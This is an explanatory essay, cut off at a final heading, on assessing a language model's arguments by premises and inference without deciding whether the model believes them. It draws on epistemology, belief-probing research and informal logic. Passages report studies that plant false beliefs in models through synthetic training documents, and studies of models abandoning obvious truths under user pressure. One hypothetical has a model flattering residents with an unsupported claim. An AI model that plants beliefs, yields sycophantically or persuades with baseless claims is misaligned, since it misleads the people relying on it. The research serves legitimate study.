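# Judging an AI model's argument without deciding what the model believes

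## What is being judged when a model gives an argument?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. People now routinely ask such programs for arguments, such as why a patient should change medicines or why a city should reject a budget. An argument is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion, and the step from premises to conclusion is the inference. When a person argues, listeners usually assume that the speaker believes the premises. That assumption is in doubt for a model because researchers disagree about whether these programs have beliefs at all. One response is to leave the dispute open and judge the argument by its premises and inference, as one might judge an unsigned pamphlet. The limits of this method are a question for epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge and justification) and argumentation theory (the study of how people give and test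 reasons).

An invented case will help. A town official asks a model whether to close a road bridge, and the model writes:

- (P1) An inspection found long cracks in two of the bridge's main girders.
- (P2) The code requires closing any bridge with such cracks.
- (C) So the town should close the bridge.

The official's deputy then instructs the same model to argue for keeping the bridge open. It writes an equally fluent case, arguing that the bridge has carried traffic for sixty years without an accident, that the detour would add twenty-five minutes to every ambulance run, and that a repair crew could start within a month. Neither text shows which side the model favours, if it favours one. A reader can still see that the second case lists considerations for keeping the bridge open without disputing the claims about the cracks and the code in (P1) and (P2).

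Someone who wonders whether to trust the model about the bridge may have any of four questions in mind:

1. **Is the argument good?** That depends on whether the inspection found the cracks, whether the code has this rule, and whether the two facts together give enough support for closing the bridge.
2. **Does the model believe its premises?** That depends on facts about the model.
3. **Did this argument produce the model's answer?** The recommendation may have come from somewhere else, for instance from a tendency in the training text for stories about cracked bridges to end in closures, with (P1) and (P2) added as decoration.
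4. **Is the reader justified in believing the conclusion?** That depends on what the reader knows and on how the reader arrived at the conclusion.

Whether the argument is good is largely independent of what the model believes. The argument may be good even if the model has no beliefs, provided the inspection report and the rule both exist. If no inspection took place, the argument fails even if the model sincerely believes (P1).

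All four questions assume that the model's sentences mean something. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the issue with Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. The bank can easily tell Lucie what the number means, but explaining what makes it mean that is much harder. Similarly, a reader of the bridge argument can read (P1) as ordinary English and compare it with the inspection report without a theory of how a program's output comes to have meaning.

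### Why the same model can argue either side

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Training on an enormous body of human writing adjusts the model until its predictions fit that writing well. The model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) shows how this becomes a conversation. Software places a hidden preface before the user's question, presenting what follows as a dialogue with a knowledgeable AI agent, and the model continues the dialogue. Later training, for example on human feedback, changes which continuations are likely but keeps the same basic procedure. Newer models that write out a reasoning trace before they answer also use this procedure, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points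 out. An instruction is part of the text that the model continues, so an instruction to defend closing the bridge makes such a defence likely, and the opposite instruction makes the opposite defence likely. Developers want models to follow instructions in this way. In a March 2026 post about the document that governs its models' behaviour, OpenAI wrote that it wants them to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from developers and users.

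Models routinely argue either side of an issue when asked. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, with each pair approaching one contentious topic from opposing political sides. Some prompts asked for an argument or a persuasive essay, others for an analysis or a funny story. A grading model then checked whether the two replies in a pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Four of the six models scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%. The grader was one of Anthropic's own models, though GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the even-handedness ratings in a check. The scores are good evidence that models will write for both sides. They don't show that either side's argument is sound, because two equally weak essays could also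 score well.

The quality of an argument could still be a clue to belief if models argue better for the side they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models, five times each, and treated a model's most frequent answer as its "prior belief". They then discarded every question on which any model's answer changed under rewording, which left 145. The models debated both sides of these questions before a weaker model acting as judge, and all four were more persuasive on the side that matched their earlier answers. But when another model compared single arguments without being told which side the writer had originally chosen, it rated the arguments against the writer's earlier answer as clearer and more relevant.

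So the results for persuasiveness and rated quality pointed in opposite directions. The persuasiveness result is also weaker evidence than it looks. In debates where both sides argued simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model was defending it, and Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own leanings played a substantial role. If the debaters had similar leanings, they would win more often on the side they favored without arguing it any better. This is plausible for models with similar training, though the experiment did not measure it. The researchers also call their measure of belief relatively weak, and they used no human judges. On current evidence, a reader of the two bridge texts would be unwise to infer the model's view from which one is better written.

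### Having good reasons and believing for them

Epistemologists distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief because of those reasons. Roderick Firth introduced the distinction in 1978, and philosophers now usually call the two propositional and doxastic justification (from the Greek *doxa*, belief). Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* gives the common definitions. A person has propositional justification to believe a claim if and only if she has sufficient epistemic reasons to believe it, which are roughly reasons that bear on whether the claim is true. Her belief in the claim is doxastically justified if and only if she has propositional justification for it, she believes it, and her belief is appropriately connected to those reasons.

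Most philosophers call that connection a *basing relation* but disagree about what basing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that, on causal theories, the reason must cause the belief in an appropriate way. Rival theories require the person to believe that the reason supports the claim, and some theories require both.

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* illustrates the difference with two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not. Both have followed the trial of Mr Mansour closely and have good reason to believe that he is guilty. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified.

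Suppose Miss Not stands up in the jury room and recites the evidence: the motive, the earlier threats, the eyewitnesses, and the fingerprints on the weapon. A juror who dozed through the trial now checks each item against the court record. He has the same case Miss Knowit would have given him, and it supports the verdict to the same degree. Miss Not formed her belief in a faulty way, but that doesn't weaken the evidence she recites.

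This is why the question whether an argument is good concerns propositional justification only. Melis (2018), in *The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes doxastic justification as, roughly, a property of beliefs and propositional justification as a property of propositions. To assess the bridge argument is to ask how much support (P1) and (P2) give to (C), and whether there is good reason to take them as true. Neither task mentions a belief of the author's or what that belief rests on. (How to carry out the assessment, by criteria such as the philosopher Trudy Govier's, is a separate matter.)

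Suppose a council member has the genuine inspection report but is convinced that it is a forgery. Volpe, in *Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, distinguishes what a person has justification to believe given everything else she believes from what she has justification to believe regardless of her other beliefs. Whether the council member has propositional justification to believe that the bridge should close may well depend on which of these is meant. An assessor who calls the bridge argument good should therefore have an audience in mind and say what evidence that audience has.

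Turri thinks the standard account has the two notions in the wrong order. In his example, Miss Improper bases her verdict on the same strong evidence, but she relies on reading tea leaves to conclude that the evidence makes guilt likely. Her belief is based on good reasons but is not doxastically justified, because she uses those reasons badly. Turri proposes to explain propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification. On his account, a claim is propositionally justified for a person because she has at least one way of coming to believe it that would make her belief doxastically justified. This account refers to a possible believer, but that believer can be the reader, so the assessment need not involve the model's mind. The official can reason from (P1) and (P2) to (C) whether or not the model can.

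The same reply applies even if transmission (the passing of justification from premises to conclusion) is primarily a matter of doxastic justification, because the relevant beliefs can be those of the person who works through the argument, whoever wrote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Propositional Justification versus Transmission of Doxastic Justification* reports that a few philosophers, mainly Silins and Tucker, think of transmission this way.

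Whether the *reader* is justified in believing the conclusion does involve doxastic justification. An official who checks the report and the code and concludes from them that the bridge should close is like Miss Knowit. A colleague who has both documents but agrees because the model's prose sounded authoritative is like Miss Not. Silva and Oliveira also discuss Miss Stubborn, who reasons well from the trial evidence after a recognised expert has mistakenly told her that it does not make guilt likely. They use the case to suggest that evidence about how good one's reasons are can affect whether one's belief is justified. If so, a reader with a good argument about the bridge could still not be justified in believing its conclusion, because a trusted engineer has just told her that the argument fails.

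To find out whether the argument produced the model's answer, we can ask whether the recommendation would have changed if the considerations in (P1) and (P2) had played no part in the computation. This resembles a question about basing, but it doesn't assume that the model has beliefs. The text alone does not settle it. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, a model asked why it gave an answer produces reasons that would make the answer sensible, rather than a record of its internal activations. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) goes further and claims that model outputs systematically lack proper basing. It cites cases in which models act correctly but explain themselves wrongly, and others in which they diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. These cases show that good explanation and good performance don't always go together, but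 "systematically" seems too strong a conclusion, since people also explain badly some things that they do well. Even if the claim were true of every model, (P1) and (P2) would support (C) just as much.

### Belief, acceptance, commitment and assertion

*Belief* is the state of taking a proposition to be true. *Acceptance* is a policy of using a proposition as a premise, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defence lawyer who privately doubts her client's innocence may still accept it during the trial. *Commitment* is a public obligation to defend what one has said or withdraw it. *Assertion* is the speech act of putting a proposition forward as true.

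A model's text is poor evidence of belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) concludes that degrees of belief are at best a plausible explanation of what models can do. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes a model that endorses a false claim and then elaborates on it, and notes that the model might do the same if it were only supposing the claim was true.

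Commitment is easier to judge from the text, though still open to dispute. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how models yield to pressure from users, includes a rubric for labelling a reply's final commitment from its words alone. Mentioning a claim or discussing it hypothetically does not count as adopting it, hedges do not cancel a commitment, and a one-sided affirmation counts even when the reply frames it as "from this perspective". Applied literally, these rules would label the model as committed to closing the bridge in one text and to keeping it open in the other.

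*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, points to a different verdict on the deputy's text. It distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speakers know are not direct expressions of first-person views. A persuasive essay written at a user's request is performative, so it is not a lie even if it does not reflect the model's considered views. That classification depends on both parties knowing about the request. The deputy knows he asked for a case for keeping the bridge open, but a resident who receives the text by email without the instruction may not know this.

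## Why is it hard to say what a model believes?

Whether a model has a view about the bridge depends on what it takes to have a belief, and there are two main accounts of that. On the representational account, a model believes that the girders are cracked if something inside it marks that claim as true and the mark helps determine what the model writes. On the behavioural account, which philosophers call interpretationism, a model has the belief if attributing it is part of the best way to predict what the model does. The philosophers Goldstein and Lederman give a strict version of the behavioural account, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

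Whether a model has a belief can depend on whether belief is defined by behaviour or by internal state. Suppose a model had several unrelated mechanisms for answering questions about bridges, and their answers happened to agree. We could easily predict its behaviour by crediting it with a belief, but no single internal state would correspond to that belief.

Some caution about the word "believes" predates both lines of research. In 2022, Shanahan warned against saying too readily that language models "know" things. He separates the bare model from the dialogue system built around it. Sentences that state something have a special status for people, he argues, but the bare model processes them as word sequences like any others. The dialogue system is closer to a speaker, but it does not inhabit the world that people share, so it cannot take part fully in the human practice of talking about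 what is true. Some readers took this to mean that models are only word predictors, a reading Shanahan rejects in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He was asking how people should use such words, and he did not intend his uses of "really" and "just" as metaphysical claims.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to the argument that a model cannot know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They think this confuses what a system is trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that a model might plausibly track the truth for a similar reason, because it helps the model predict text.

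### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Economists can measure a person's credence (her degree of belief) by paying her for accuracy. Under one such scheme, based on the Brier score, a forecaster who announces a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If her credence is *p*, her expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²).

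The derivative of the forecaster's expected payment with respect to *x*, the probability she announces, is 2(*p* − *x*), where *p* is the probability she believes. She therefore expects to earn most by announcing exactly what she believes. This doesn't work on a model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read every number in a model's computation, change any of them and run the model again, which nobody can do with a forecaster's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for a model's beliefs in its computation.

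The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence. Researchers train the probe on sentences whose truth they know, and it learns to classify new ones as true or false from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information that correlates with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for counting such information as belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

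*Accuracy* requires the probe's classifications to be mostly right where the model should have true beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and false ones would rarely do that. Researchers test for accuracy by running the probe on settled facts that were not in its training set. But truth correlates with other properties on such facts. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also easy to verify online and most Westerners believe it, so a probe might be detecting either of those properties instead.

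A probe can accurately label sentences as true or false without detecting truth itself, as an early failure shows. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that achieved high accuracy on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had received some training on other negated sentences.

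*Coherence* requires a probe's classifications to be consistent with one another. A probe that assigns 90% to a claim should assign about 10% to its negation. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and if it works on two sentences separately, it should work on the two joined by "and". We can run these tests without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should still add up to one. Burns and colleagues built a probe around coherence in 2022, but it also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it with negations. Herrmann and Levinstein think the problem is that too many things are coherent. For instance, what is true in an imaginary world obeys the same rules for "not" and "and" as what is true in this one.

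*Uniformity* requires that the same way of decoding the activations work across subjects. A researcher could train a probe on statements about the locations of cities and then test it on statements about the sizes of numbers. If the pattern that indicated truth for cities indicated falsehood for numbers, the representation would not meet this requirement.

*Use* requires the representation to guide what the model writes. A probe cannot establish this by itself, because it only reads the activations. A natural test is to change them, for example by shifting the model's marking of "the girders are cracked" from true to false, and see whether the model stops recommending closure. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) gives a reason to take this criterion seriously. Some information that can be recovered from a system's internal states may have no effect on which conclusions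 the system keeps. Other information may affect those conclusions but be unavailable when the system assesses its own reasoning. In Agolli's example, an AI agent correctly finds a security flaw in some software. A generally reliable evaluator then mistakenly warns that investigations of this kind are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion. Asked whether the conclusion is justified, it would presumably say no. This thought experiment doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a model's report about itself cannot simply replace the test of use.

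Even a probe that met all four criteria on settled facts might not tell the official what the model believes about the bridge. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the test sets cannot include disputed claims, such as that humans have free will, although people want to know what models think about them. "The town should close the bridge" is also disputed, so a researcher would have to test the probe on facts about capitals and penguins and assume that it also works for the bridge.

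In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a more ambitious goal, which he calls *thought logging*. A thought-logging system would use facts about a model's algorithm, and perhaps its environment, to list as many of the model's propositional attitudes (states such as believing, hoping or doubting that something is so) as possible over time. An extended version would also record reasons and mechanisms. From a full log, the official could learn whether the model believed (P1) and whether (P1) led to the recommendation. Chalmers presents this as a highly nontrivial research challenge. He notes that even for humans, such logs exist only piecemeal and are based largely on behaviour.

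### How deeply do models hold a planted falsehood?

Another way to study belief is to try to create one and then measure it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods: stating the claim in a persuasive hidden prompt, editing specific parts of the network, and training the model further on 40,000 machine-written documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

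They then measured what they call *belief depth*, which has three parts:

- **Generality.** Does the model apply the claim in other tasks? After planting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the researchers asked for the code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the claim survive a challenge? In one test they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.
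- **Internal representation.** Do the activations for the planted claim resemble those for claims the model learned in the ordinary way?

Models applied the false claims widely after either prompting or document training. The claims usually survived a challenge only after document training, and even then the absurd ones remained fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated it. This makes it hard to say yes or no when asked whether the model believed the law.

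In the prompted models, ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as true, but the models often abandoned those claims in debate. So a model may drop a claim after a few objections even when a probe indicates that the model represents it as true.

Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe for a smaller model, training the probe on 59 subjects at a time and testing it on the sixtieth. It picked out most of the planted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones. They caution that the probe may have detected a by-product of training rather than secret disbelief. Their synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

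*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods by training a model on synthetic documents to treat any facts in a tagged part of its prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but over several turns of push-back the model abandoned the resulting beliefs more easily than models trained on a single fact each. The deputy's instruction was only a prompt, and it didn't ask the model to take anything as true. If a model so easily abandons claims that its prompt states outright, there is little reason to expect an instruction to argue a side to produce any belief.

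### What does a stated confidence measure?

Researchers often report how confident a model is, such as 75% sure of an answer, without looking inside it. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street defend three claims about such reports. Their semantic claim is that scientists generally mean the reports literally. Many of these scientists want to build honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that merely imitates a well-calibrated speaker. The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, or degrees of belief, though the evidence is inconclusive. A probe that successfully predicts truth doesn't settle the question, because it could do so from a model's desires if those correlated with truth. The epistemic claim is that reports of a model's confidence may be generally false even if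 models have credences, because the techniques used to produce the reports may not track those credences.

This third claim matters most here, since it doesn't depend on any doubt about machine minds. Keeling and Street examine three techniques.

The simplest way to find out how strongly a model believes something is to ask it for a number. But a model picks each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so the same question could have produced a different number.

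A researcher can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. The counts then depend on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. A model computes a score *x* for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities by

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that the model gives the first with probability 75% at *T* = 1, which is odds of three to one. At *T* = 0.5 the odds become nine to one and the probability 90%. At *T* = 2 the probability falls to about 63%. Nothing in the model has changed, so these figures cannot all be its credence. Keeling and Street allow that *T* = 1, the usual value in training, is a principled choice if the lottery also includes every token. What they find missing is a positive reason to think that even these frequencies reveal a credence.

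The remaining technique is to treat the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its credence. But that is the probability of a token, whereas a credence concerns a proposition, and "sure" or "absolutely" would affirm the same proposition. One fix is to divide the total probability of the affirmative answers by the total for affirmative and negative answers together. If the affirmative answers have 70% and the negative ones 10%, this gives a credence of 70/80, or 87.5%. But this calculation leaves out answers like "probably", which might have another 12%. That answer also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine it with the rest. The probabilities can also change when the question changes from "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

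The randomness of a single report is mainly a reason to collect several, and people also give slightly different numbers on different days. The missing link between the measurements and a credence is a more serious objection.

### Does belief predict what models do?

One way to supply that link is to check whether a model's stated confidence fits the rest of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to the much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, asking the models to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

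For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts. Three were for a probability estimate, and thirteen were for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. The model might be told to screen if the probability of disease is at least 1/(*r* + 1). It might instead be offered a bet that wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Or it might be told that missing a case is *r* times as bad as a needless screening. Anyone who maximises expected value should choose the same way in all three. With *r* = 2, that means screening whenever the probability is at least one in three.

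Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For the decisions, they used the equation

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*z*) = ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)], and α and β can differ from prompt to prompt. The condition β > 0 ensures that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Some condition like this is necessary, because a single real number could otherwise encode any behaviour at all and the test would be empty.

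They then inferred *z* for new cases from the likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate for domains and wordings not used to fit the equation. These models also showed little sign of the framing effects that led weaker ones to treat a bet differently from an equivalent rule. For the best models, the answer to one plain question about probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined.

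This partly answers Keeling and Street. On these tasks, the number a strong model reports is clearly connected to its later choices. But Keeling and Street are asking about a mental state that causes behaviour, and a number can predict behaviour without being such a state. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. That denial would be much harder for an interpretationist to defend.

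Some of the fit may also come from the cases. Patients differ widely in their risk of kidney disease, so a program that competently estimated the risk from scratch for every prompt would give consistent answers. A further experiment by Smolin and Wilder partly addresses this possibility. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then drew five probability estimates from each piece. About half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written first. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than those that followed different reasoning. So something beyond the facts of the case carries over from a model's estimates to its decisions. The model also may not have one belief about a patient, since two conversations can lead it to different estimates.

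This evidence comes from one-off questions with two possible answers, and none of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay. It suggests that the official could learn a good deal about what a strong model would recommend by asking it neutrally how likely the bridge is to fail. The model's answer would not show which of the two bridge texts, if either, expresses a belief.

### Can pressure dislodge an obvious truth?

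A model may answer neutral questions consistently but change its answers when someone pressures it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, by Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, tested this with five statements that most people would never seriously doubt: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They ran five conversations per statement with each of eight models available in October 2025, and repeated the test with eight successor models in February 2026.

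In the conversations, the user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model only repeats its training data, exploited its earlier concessions, or criticised its habits of argument, but offered no evidence against the statements. The researchers counted a failure if the model endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement about the truth. Every model failed at least once on every statement. The older models typically failed within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted the appeals to friendship and failed only after sceptical arguments about whether they could know anything.

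The way failures were counted makes these striking results look stronger than they are. A model that gave way in one of five conversations counts the same as a model that gave way in all five, and Sokol and colleagues report no rates. Suspending judgement about arithmetic after a long discussion of scepticism also counts as a failure, though it seems much less serious than asserting that 2 + 2 = 5. No human took the test. The procedure is also unclear, because the methods section describes conversations that stopped at the first failure, while the caption of the main chart describes conversations that ran for all 20 turns.

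The study shows that none of these truths was immune to such pressure in the tested models. It doesn't show that the models lacked ordinary beliefs, since people also revise those easily, for instance when they hear that a friend has moved. Sokol and colleagues say their argument does not require settling whether models have beliefs.

Their findings contrast with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose document-trained model often maintained planted falsehoods through four turns of specific objections. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, the pressure and the length of the conversations all differed. But they suggest that there are several kinds of resistance to pressure, and that a model could do well on a test of one and badly on a test of another.

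### What the uncertainty supports

Models may still have beliefs despite these difficulties. A probe that fails may have been applied in the wrong place, and Keeling and Street's epistemic claim explicitly allows for credences that current techniques miss. On an interpretationist view, Smolin and Wilder's results even support attributing beliefs to the strongest models. The uncertainty is a reason to use, where possible, a method that doesn't require knowing what a model believes. For example, the official, who may have to decide about the bridge this week, can ask for the inspection report today.

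## How can an argument be judged by its premises and inference alone?

The inspection report can show whether (P1) is true, but the official still has to decide whether the argument is any good. Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language, offers tests for this. In their 1977 textbook, *Logical Self-Defense*, Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair taught students to test premises for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Trudy Govier based her own textbook on a version of the same tests. *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (Allen, 2013) gives her definition, which does not mention the arguer's beliefs: an argument is cogent if and only if its premises are acceptable, are relevant to the conclusion, and provide adequate or good grounds for it.

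### From a text to a verdict

In *Judging Arguments*, Blair divides assessment into stages, each of which relies on the one before. The assessor starts by finding the conclusion. Words such as "so" and "because" help, but people also use them to explain things. Blair therefore suggests also checking whether some of the sentences would make a plausible case for another one. If they would, it is reasonable to read the passage as an argument for that sentence. In the bridge text, "So" introduces (C), and the other two sentences would support it.

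Next the assessor lists the premises. She leaves out sentences that only clarify or are irrelevant, and replaces pronouns with the names of what they refer to. Blair advises changing as little else as possible, because a rewrite can remove loaded words and make an argument look better than it was.

(P1) and (P2) don't quite reach (C). Inspectors make mistakes, and a crew may have repaired the girders since. There may also be emergencies in which a town should break its own code. The argument therefore needs two more premises:

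- (P3) The inspection was right, and nobody has repaired the girders since.
- (P4) The town should do what the code requires in this case.

A quicker way to fill the gap is to add "If (P1) and (P2) are true, then the town should close the bridge." Logicians call this the argument's *associated conditional*. Adding it always makes an argument valid, meaning that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. But the new premise is often questionable, and the assessor can't tell from it what to check, whereas with (P3) she at least knows to call the maintenance crew.

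The philosopher David Hitchcock objects to supplying premises at all. Every argument, he says, assumes some general rule that licenses the step from premises to conclusion. If we add that rule as a premise, the new argument assumes another rule, and so on forever. The objection has some force against (P4), which is close to being such a rule, and much less against (P3), which is a plain factual claim. The official can list (P4) as a premise or examine it as part of the inference, but either way she has to decide whether anything outweighs the code.

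The choice of which missing premise to add matters more when a model wrote the text. Robert Ennis, another philosopher of critical thinking, distinguished *used* assumptions, which the arguer implicitly accepts, from *needed* assumptions, which the argument requires. Blair reports that Govier concentrates on used assumptions, though she also allows a missing premise that the direction of the reasoning implies. To find a model's used assumptions, an assessor would have to ask what the model thinks. To find the needed assumptions, the assessor only has to look for what would close the gap between the stated premises and the conclusion, so a method that leaves belief aside has to rely on those.

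Govier counts a premise as acceptable if, for example, it is supported by a cogent argument, appropriate testimony or expert authority, or if it is common knowledge. A premise is unacceptable if reliable knowledge refutes it, if it is too vague for anyone to say what evidence would bear on it, or if nobody would accept it without already accepting the conclusion. (P1) is acceptable if the official has a genuine report, and (P2) is acceptable if she can find the rule in the code.

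Blair treats relevance as all or nothing. A premise is relevant if its truth would, in the absence of other grounds, make the conclusion more likely or plausible. People's arguments do contain irrelevant reasons, and an assessor has to set those aside before weighing the rest. Blair therefore keeps the relevance test, even though it may seem redundant because irrelevant premises could never be sufficient.

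To test sufficiency, she can look for counter-examples, situations in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and judge how likely they are. If (P1) and (P2) are her only premises, one counter-example is that a crew welded the girders last week. A call to the crew would rule it out. If she can think of few others, and those are far-fetched, the inference is strong.

The deputy's text is the weaker argument. Its three premises, about the accident-free record, the extra twenty-five minutes for ambulances and the early repairs, are all relevant and may well be acceptable. But on Blair's account, whether reasons are sufficient also depends on whether the arguer has answered the case against the conclusion, and the deputy's text doesn't address the cracks or the code. The official can judge this without knowing which text, if either, the model believes.

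People can reach different verdicts on the same argument. Arguments about what to do rest partly on values, and Blair accepts that two people can agree on every fact and still weigh the values differently. A resident whose father has a weak heart may give those twenty-five minutes more weight than the official does. Even with arguments about facts, Blair regards evaluations as judgement calls that may themselves need defending. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, he reviews the three criteria after thirty years of criticism and concludes that they still have a place, though "in much-modified roles". Hoffmann and Catrambone argue that it is at least possible to identify objectively bad arguments, and they offer eight criteria for doing so.

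### Do the premises have to be true?

In traditional logic, an argument is *sound* if its premises are true and its form is valid. This standard is stricter than cogency, because a cogent argument's premises can be acceptable but false, and can give good grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

Suppose a clerk has put the wrong bridge's name on the inspection report. The official has good reason to accept (P1), but it is false. The argument is therefore unsound, though it can still be cogent for her on Govier's definition.

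Govier has several reasons for requiring premises to be acceptable rather than true. Past scientists reasoned from beliefs that we now think were false, and she thinks it unreasonable to say that none of their arguments was cogent. She also thinks that a truth requirement gives little practical guidance, because people can only work from the evidence they have. Finally, a true premise gives an audience no reason to believe the conclusion if they have no reason to believe the premise.

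Allen replies that a defender of the truth requirement can accept nearly all of this. People convinced by an argument with a false premise may be blameless if they had good evidence for it. A truth requirement can also come with practical advice on how to tell what is true, just as Govier's definition comes with lists of conditions. Allen also suspects that a false claim cannot count in favour of anything. If the suspect's fingerprints are not on the murder weapon, the claim that they are does nothing to show that he is the killer. Allen calls this an intuition he can support only with examples.

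He proposes to keep both standards. An argument is good only if its premises are true, and it is good *relative to an audience* only if that audience is justified in accepting them as true. This deals well with the clerk's mistake. The argument about the bridge is bad, because nobody found cracks in that bridge, but it is good relative to the official until somebody notices the error. She did nothing wrong in relying on it, and she should stop once she finds out.

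### Acceptable to whom?

Govier says that it must be reasonable for the person addressed to accept the premises, and that anyone appraising an argument is, for the moment, that person. Vorobej (2009) builds the same idea into his definition in *Cogency*, where an argument is cogent for a particular person in a particular context when it is rational for that person to be persuaded by the evidence in its premises.

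This causes trouble when a text reaches different readers. The official has the inspection report, so (P1) is acceptable to her. If she forwards the model's argument to a resident who has never seen the report, (P1) may not be acceptable to him. An engineer who knows that the clerk mixed up the names has good reason to reject it. The same three sentences can therefore be cogent for one reader and not for the other two. These judgments are consistent, just as a ladder can be long enough for one roof and too short for another. But when thousands of people may read a text, "this is a good argument" is incomplete without saying for which readers.

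More worryingly, a writer could make an argument "acceptable" by flattering its readers. Asked to persuade residents who distrust the council, a model might add that the council has hidden safety reports before, and the residents may agree at once. Blair's version of the test rules this out by separating what a person accepts from what she is *entitled* to accept. She is entitled to accept a premise if she knows it or reasonably believes it, if it is known or reasonable to believe in her surroundings, or if it follows from other things she is entitled to accept. Without evidence of hidden reports, the residents' agreement makes the argument more persuasive but no better. A person can also refuse a premise that she ought to accept, as does the council member from earlier who is convinced that the genuine report is a forgery.

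### How much doubt can a valid argument pass on?

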